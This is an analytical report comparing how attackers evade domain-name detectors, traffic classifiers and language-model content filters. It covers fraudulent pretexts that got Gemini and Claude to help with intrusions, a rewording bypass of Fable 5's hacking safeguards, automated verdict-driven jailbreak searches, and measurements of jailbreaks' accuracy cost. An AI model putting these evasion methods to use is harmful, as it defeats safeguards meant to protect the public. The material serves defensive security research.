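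The largest example Infoblox had found by 2024 was a group it named Revolver Rabbit. According to Infoblox, the group had registered over 500,000 domains and paid more than $1 million in fees, or about $2 a name. Infoblox also reported finding tens of thousands of new registered-DGA names every day, most of which other security companies had not noticed. Infoblox sells products that address this problem, and its figures cover far more than botnets. Its *RDGAs The Next Chapter in Domain Generation Algorithms* includes advertising and VPNs among the uses, as well as malware.

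Even Revolver Rabbit's purpose is unclear. Infoblox at first struggled to work out what the domains were for, and later called the group an "infrastructure actor". Centripetal's *Revolver Rabbit and the Rise of RDGAs* reports that Infoblox found some of the domains used as control servers in samples of XLoader, a malware family. Many had started as harmless advertising pages. Criminals may have taken over some names after the original owner let them expire, so not all 500,000 should be counted as malicious.

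An operator who pays $2 a name has little reason to train a better generator. If a detector blocks 90% of the names, each working name costs $20. Perfect evasion would save $1,800 on 100 working names, which is unlikely to pay for much research. Evasion is worth more if the detector blocks 99.9% of names, because 100 working names would then cost $200,000. Low prices help operators most against detectors that a simple generator already evades fairly often.

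Buying domain names in bulk also creates a new pattern that defenders can detect. Infoblox monitors at the batch level by looking for clusters of names that appear to have one owner. A more natural-looking name does not help much if the same buyer registered thousands of others at the same time.

### What a refused registration means

PKDGA's design treats a refused registration as a sign that a detector flagged the domain. This was true on the researchers' own name server, but it usually doesn't hold in practice.

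A registrar, the company that sells domain names, usually refuses a name because somebody already owns it. Other common reasons are that the payment failed or that the registry (the organisation that runs an ending such as .com) has reserved the name. None of these reasons shows whether a domain detector would flag the name.

Plohmann's figures suggest that refusals could even mislead a generator. Of the 9,646 names that had an owner before the malware appeared, 8,726 came from the three DGAs that combine words. About 7% of the names from those three were already taken, compared with roughly one in 20,000 from the others. People register names that look natural. A generator that treated every refusal as a block would learn that random letters do better than words, although detectors usually catch random letters more easily.

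A successful registration is no more informative. Aaron reports in *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand* that of 85 million names registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com, security blocklists had already listed 8.5 million for malicious activity. The estimated total, including names the blocklists had missed, was about twice that. At one registrar, 88% of the new names ended up on a blocklist. Many of these names may have looked harmless when they were bought, but the figures make it unlikely that registrars routinely screen out malicious ones.

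The detectors that matter to an operator run in companies' networks and at internet providers, and they also give little feedback. The operator may notice that devices in one network have stopped connecting, but this signal is slow, and it is ambiguous because the owners may have cleaned or unplugged the devices.

The closest real case to Nie and colleagues' assumption is the .eu registry, which screens new registrations with PREMADOMA, a system it developed with researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium. PREMADOMA predicts which registrations are malicious, and the registry can hold back a suspicious name until the buyer has confirmed their identity. An attacker could notice the delay and so learn something like a verdict.

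However, that verdict depends more on the buyer than on the name. PREMADOMA relies heavily on similarities between the buyer's details and those in earlier malicious registrations, and on the services that bulk buyers tend to use. A generator that only changed the spelling of its names would hardly affect the result. It would also have to make many registrations to learn, and the system looks for series of related registrations. Even if an attacker learned to get names past the .eu registry, there is no reason to expect those names to pass a detector in a company's network.

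### How people misuse language models

A language-model provider can see what its customers type, so its reports describe evasion more directly than domain records do. In November 2025, Google reported that hackers it linked to China had asked its Gemini model for help with a computer system they had broken into. When Gemini refused, they claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and it helped. The hackers then used the same pretext for other requests.

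These hackers did learn from a verdict, but by hand, and they seem to have needed only one or a few attempts. Once they had a pretext that worked, they reused it, much as MAB-Malware reuses changes that have already got a file past a detector. Because the safeguard was so easy to get past, an automated search would have been a waste of effort.

Anthropic described a more ambitious case in the same month. A group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The group split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and posed as a security company testing a client's defences. Brown and colleagues simulated a similar attack when they tested monitors of a user's whole history, but the group used one capable model throughout.

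Neither company described an automated search for wordings that pass. However, both cases involved hacking, for which developers had weaker safeguards in 2025 than for biological weapons. The cases show how people get past a fairly weak defence, but they are little evidence of what the same groups would do if simple pretexts stopped working.

Some groups can already send as many queries as a long search would need. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. That is 20 times as many queries as the larger of the UK AI Security Institute's two searches against filters. Such a search might lose 33,000 accounts if half its queries drew flags, which is not far above the number the companies used. The companies were not trying to get dangerous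 content past a filter, though, so most of their requests probably looked ordinary, and their accounts may have lasted much longer than accounts that kept collecting refusals.

### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

The most consequential evasion of a content filter so far was simple, and it was found by researchers rather than criminals. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found a way past its hacking safeguards and told Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and then spoke to the treasury secretary.

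The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw its newest models. It then banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The Amazon researchers had given Fable 5 some code with known flaws. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, reports that the model refused one request about the code but did much the same work when asked differently. It repaired the flaws, and the researchers turned its output into test scripts by hand. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so both attackers and the people responsible for fixing the code could use the same answers to locate weaknesses.

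Accounts differed on how serious this was. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the main worry was the model's ability to write "proofs of concept", which demonstrate that someone can exploit a flaw (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow and said the demonstration the company had seen involved only minor, known flaws. Its fuller account at the end of June added that in one case the model had produced code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

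If those tests are right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the bypass. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They pointed out that other available models, including Chinese ones, could review code in the same way. The government objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official complained about how the company had responded to the concerns.

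Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have read them. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, which is roughly the trade-off she had predicted. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and an attacker who saw the new refusals would presumably try something else.

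The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extraordinarily strong. That is compatible with what Amazon found, because in Anthropic's view the bypass worked only on requests in the filter's safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. The bypass counts as a successful attack if success means getting any answer the filter was supposed to block, but not if it depends on what the attacker could do afterwards.

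### Why attackers keep to simple methods

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and four colleagues, argues that real attackers usually defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics. Most full-knowledge attacks depend on computing gradients, but the team could not identify anyone who had done this in a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). They urged researchers to consider what an attack costs the attacker, which many academic papers leave out.

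*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors. Outsiders normally cannot see such a detector's internals, and its owners did not design it to answer outsiders' queries. The paper argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require neither access to the internals nor answers to queries. CharBot is the equivalent among domain generators. This argument also suits the paper's own proposal to avoid resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks.

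The botnet record fits the claim about gradients well, but PKDGA and the UK AI Security Institute's search did not need gradients either. Apruzzese and colleagues' findings are therefore a good reason to doubt that criminals use full-knowledge attacks, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would use verdicts from a public chatbot. Their point about cost applies to both kinds of attack. Hackers who can get an answer with a made-up competition have no reason to pay for 660,000 queries, but that could change if that pretext stopped working.

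### Evasion that nobody records

All these records include only what somebody noticed. To find new DGAs, Plohmann searched about 960,000 different names that malware had looked up in test environments. He removed popular and already known names, then scored the rest on signs such as unusual letter combinations, randomness and length. This is a sensible way to find ordinary DGAs, but it would tend to miss a generator whose names looked natural. The finding that malware uses crude generators is therefore partly a result of how he searched.

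Infoblox reports that the Hancitor malware used a registered DGA for years while most of the security industry failed to notice how it produced its domain names. Its method was fairly simple and did not involve learning from a detector, so a trained generator might also go unrecognised for that long.

The absence of known cases may be only weak evidence that none exist. If 13 botnets used a trained generator and analysts had only a 5% chance of recognising each one, there would be about a 51% chance that they had recognised none. The 5% is only an illustration, and analysts who capture the malware can find the generator in its code however natural its domain names look, so a large number of undiscovered cases is less likely, at least for generators that run on the infected devices.

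Developers' reports on misuse have a similar gap, because a prompt that gets past a filter raises no flag. The developer has to find it another way, such as through a tip, a later mistake by the same user or a search of old conversations. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly so that it can look for earlier uses of a newly discovered bypass within that period. Developers may also leave a working evasion out of their reports so that others do not copy it.

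Providers are more likely to notice a search for a way past their filters than the evasion it produces. The UK AI Security Institute's search drew many flags before it succeeded, and a provider that reviewed flagged accounts would have had a good chance of noticing a similar search by a criminal group. The lack of reports of such searches is therefore some evidence that long searches against the major providers' filters have been rare. It is hardly any evidence about attackers who practise on their own substitute filter, because the refusals would all be on their own computers, where providers could not see them.

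## Where domain names, network traffic and prompts differ

The experiments on domain names and traffic suggest that an attacker who collects enough verdicts can also get past a content filter. That prediction depends on how similar the two problems are. The last column of the table below shows whether each difference favours the attacker or the defender when the target is a content filter instead of a domain detector, and what kind of evidence supports that judgement.

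| Point of comparison | Domain names | Network traffic | Prompts | Side favoured, and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must survive | A valid, free, reproducible name | The encrypted payload | A correct, useful answer | Defender; measured, but very small for the best attack |
| Barriers | Usually one detector | Usually one classifier | Refusals, filters, sometimes account monitoring | Defender; partly measured |
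| Verdict | Rarely visible | Inferred from blocked connections | Usually immediate | Attacker; product behaviour |
| Price of an attempt | About $2 per registered name | Little, but an address may be lost | About a cent | Attacker; published prices |
| Identity | Buyer's details | Network address | Account, sometimes a government ID | Defender; argument |
| Tolerable false positives | Below 1% | Low | 0.05% to nearly everything in one subject | Defender; mostly argument |
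| Retraining | Slow for both sides | Fast for the censor | Fast for both sides | Defender; measured for known attacks |
| Ways to vary the input | Letters, digits, hyphens | Packet sizes and timing | Anything the model understands | Attacker; argument |
| Reuse of one success | Any number of names | Many connections | Many requests | Neither; measured |

### What an evasive input must preserve

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes four limits on an attacker who alters an object to evade a classifier. The attacker can make only certain changes. The altered object must still serve its purpose and look plausible to a person who examines it, and the changes must survive any automatic clean-up before classification.

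These limits hardly restrict a domain name. Drichel and colleagues require an evasive name to be valid, unregistered and different from earlier ones. It doesn't need to mean anything, and nobody reads it. Unregistered names are also plentiful. Even if all of the about 160.8 million .com names in 2023 had been seven characters long, they would have used at most 0.2% of the possible seven-character names.

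Botnets also require the operator and the infected devices to derive the same list of names from the same seed, and Nie and colleagues build this requirement into PKDGA. It restricts the generator more than the names it produces. The operator has to finish training the generator before sending it to the devices, and can't then adjust single names in response to verdicts without sending out something new.

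Reshaped traffic has to deliver a message, so Liu and colleagues require every original byte to arrive in the right order, but they set no upper limit on padding or delay. Amoeba's padding often made up about half of the data sent, which slowed the connection without damaging its contents. Packet loss can make the disguise less effective. When the researchers trained Amoeba on traffic without packet loss and tested it on traffic with losses of 2.5% to 10%, its success rate fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. Training with some packet loss almost eliminated this drop.

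A prompt has to do much more than a domain name, because the model must still understand the request and answer it correctly. The filter also judges the request by its meaning, so the attacker has to hide that meaning from the filter while keeping it clear to the model. This is the best argument that evasion should be harder for prompts than for domain names. If it is right, jailbreaks that get past the safeguards will often produce poor answers, and researchers have tested this prediction.

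### How much usefulness jailbreaks cost

It takes an expert to judge whether a harmful answer is any good. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers. They then jailbroke the models and calculated the share of normal accuracy that was lost:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

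Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

Across eight kinds of attack, models lost anywhere from almost none to 92% of their accuracy. One attack reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school maths problems from about 94% to about 8%. Two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got an answer more than 99% of the time, but attacks on that model made it lose up to 26% of its accuracy. How often an attack got an answer did not predict how good the answers were.

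The wrong answers could also look convincing. In one example, a jailbroken model wrote a detailed solution with a mistake in the middle and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. Someone who needed the model's help with the problem would probably not have noticed. A filter's verdict does not reveal such mistakes, so an attacker who learns only from verdicts could develop a method that reliably passes the filter but produces bad answers. A domain generator does not have this problem, because any name that passes the detector serves its purpose.

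Cunningham and colleagues found similar losses with two attacks that had worked against Anthropic's older filters. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the attacks removed about half and 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, respectively. The researchers still expected attackers to find methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

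Later measurements support that expectation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%.

The two studies' findings differ on whether a better model reduces the tax. Nikolić and colleagues found no reduction when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The difference may come from the attacks. Some of the most damaging attacks in the earlier study used another language model to rewrite the request, and a better target model cannot recover information lost in the rewriting. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study encoded the request, and a more capable model is better at decoding it. In a sample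 of transcripts, Zhu and colleagues found that successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers.

The most important result for verdict-only attacks comes from Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, who ran the UK AI Security Institute's automated search against the company's deployed filters. The resulting jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got 92% to 100% of exchanges past the newest filter, depending on the model. Versions that evaded the filter better did not produce worse answers. The researchers think this is because the attack leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the rest.

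The need to preserve meaning therefore protects filters against many jailbreaks, but hardly at all against the one that an automated search found using verdicts. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lost usefulness when arguing that a model is safe, and that advice seems right for questions with short answers.

The tax may be higher on longer tasks. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Small losses can add up over many steps. If a jailbreak made each step of a ten-step task fail 2% of the time, the whole task would fail about 18% of the time. But Nikolić and colleagues found no higher tax on harder maths problems, and the later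 study had only five sets of questions, so the effect of difficulty is uncertain.

### More barriers to pass

A generated domain name usually has to get past one detector in each network, while a harmful request to a language model may have to get past the model's own refusals, one or two filters and batch-level monitoring. If two of these barriers each let through 10% of attempts and their errors were unrelated, only 1% would pass both.

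Tests on Anthropic's early prototype support the view that defenders have this advantage. The input filter and the output filter each stopped at least three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

However, a learner can train on the barriers' combined verdict instead of defeating them one at a time. Drichel and colleagues reliably evaded two domain detectors at once after adapting their attacks to both. Extra barriers probably help most by delaying the learner's first success, because until then it has little to learn from.

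The 92% to 100% evasion rate in the Anthropic study counts every exchange that the filter did not block, which would include exchanges in which the model itself refused. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy separately, on harmless questions, so the study does not give the share of harmful requests that both passed the filter and got a correct answer.

### Verdicts that arrive quickly and cost little

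Attackers get verdicts more easily from language models than from systems that screen domain names or network traffic. They learn little about any detector from a refused domain registration. A person evading censorship has to work out from later failures which connection triggered a block. Some censors respond quickly, and Liu and colleagues cite a case in which China's national firewall blocked a type of connection within a second. Others decide only after many packets or when the connection ends.

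Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 shows users when a filter has moved their request to another model. Developers know that this helps attackers. When Anthropic made its one hidden group of safeguards visible, its developer account said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", in a post reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

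The difference clearly favours the attacker, although the evidence comes from how products behave, not from an experiment comparing the three settings. Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that more informative replies shorten adaptive attacks also supports this conclusion.

Prompts are also cheaper to test than domain names. At Fable 5's launch price of about a cent for a 1,000-token prompt, a search of 660,000 queries would cost $6,600, whereas registering that many domains at $2 each would cost $1.32 million, or 200 times as much. A botnet operator would pay only for the registrations that went through, but those are the attempts that count as successes for a generator like PKDGA. The difference in cost disappears if the operator can practise on a copy of the detector, because those queries are free.

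### Accounts tie attempts together

A language-model provider can link each attempt to an account and close that account without cutting off anyone else. Censors usually have less control over individual users. According to Liu and colleagues, they tend to block the server's address or port and rarely the user's own address, because many people may share it.

The account can also affect the verdict. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is reducing false positives partly by using "a range of account trust signals", which it does not specify. If these signals change how strictly the filter treats a request, the attacker no longer controls everything the filter judges. Verdicts from a new account might then poorly predict verdicts on an established one, much as a test lookup does not reproduce the traffic that a context-aware domain detector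 examines.

Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic also began checking the identities of some consumer account holders by asking for a government ID and a live selfie. According to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*, the checks may appear during routine reviews of the platform or for other safety reasons. They are not meant to be hard for honest users, who get several attempts. Users can resolve most failures by retaking the photo in better light or using a different government ID, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

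Such checks should make banned accounts more expensive to replace, which favours the defender. This is an inference, because Anthropic does not appear to have published how many fraudulent accounts the checks stop. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts it reported in February 2026 predate the checks. Because the checks apply only to selected accounts, an attacker might also never face one.

### Room for false positives

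Most domain detectors in real use would aim for a false-positive rate below 1%, according to Drichel and colleagues. Censors also try to avoid blocking harmless traffic. Liu and colleagues assume that a censor will not block a whole server address, because thousands of unrelated services may use it.

A content filter that checks all traffic also needs to flag only a small share of it, and the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged only 0.05% of exchanges. But a developer can choose to be much stricter about one dangerous subject. Anthropic says it started with a very broad biology filter so that it could release Fable 5 while it kept refining the filter, instead of delaying the release.

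A strict filter gives a learner fewer early passes, so this freedom helps the defender, though it is hard to tell how much. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, but nobody seems to have measured how the filter's threshold affects the number of verdicts a learner needs.

Strict filters can hinder outside testing as well as annoy customers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. The model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, and some evaluators withheld prompts because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. If outsiders cannot test a model properly, they may miss weaknesses that its developer would want to know about.

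### Who can change faster

To retrain a domain detector on a new generator, a defender usually has to capture the malware and reverse-engineer it first. The botnet operator is slow too, because every infected device needs the new generator. Both sides can move quickly with a language model, because the provider receives the full text of every attack and can update the filter for all users at once, and the attacker can send a new prompt within seconds.

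The measurements favour the defender when the developer has already seen the attack. The retrained filter in *Rapid Response* needed only one example of each type of attack to block most variants. Peng and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match known attacks. With one example of each type, this defence reduced the success of those same types more than 15-fold, but it worked less well on variants. These tests assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if too late to stop it.

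Real filters can take longer to improve, because each change may affect legitimate users. Anthropic had a new hacking filter ready within three weeks of the government's order on Fable 5, but still had to reduce its false positives. Attackers have sometimes been much faster. Peng and colleagues noted in 2024 that even leading defences had been publicly broken within hours of release.

Nobody knows whether the attacker or the detector would win if both kept learning. Liu and colleagues leave open whether Amoeba and a censor's classifier would reach a balance if both were repeatedly retrained. Updating a content filter quickly clearly helps against copies of a known attack, but it is less certain to help against an attacker who keeps searching after every update.

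### More ways to ask, and one answer for many requests

A request can take many more forms than a domain name, because the attacker can change the language, the format, the supposed purpose or the order of the conversation. This favours the attacker, but how much depends on the share of inputs that pass the detector and still work, and on how easily a learner can find them. The number of possible inputs is a poor measure of the advantage because both sets are too large to search fully. The part of a domain name that an operator registers can have up to 63 characters, which already allows about 10⁹⁹ names.

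A prompt can be worded in many ways, but Anthropic's results suggest that the share of wordings that evade a filter and still get accurate answers can be small. Most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never got past the newest filter, although many came from experienced testers. Of the few that often got past it, only the one from the automated search lowered accuracy by less than 5% on all three filtered models. The next best lowered it by 10% to 14% on two of them. Anthropic may have trained the filter on some of the testers' reports, so unfamiliar methods could do better.

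One universal jailbreak can work for most questions in a subject. In the Anthropic study, one run of the search produced 135 versions, and the researchers picked one at random for each question. If an attacker used 660,000 queries on the search and then made 10,000 harmful requests, the search would add only 66 queries per request.

Because attackers can reuse a jailbreak across many requests, a content filter is a more attractive target than a malware detector that they have to evade one file at a time. Reuse does not make it more attractive than a domain detector, since a trained generator can also produce any number of names. Reuse is also riskier with language models, because the attacker has to send the jailbreak to the provider with every request. A provider that recognises the jailbreak once can block the other versions and search its stored conversations for earlier uses.
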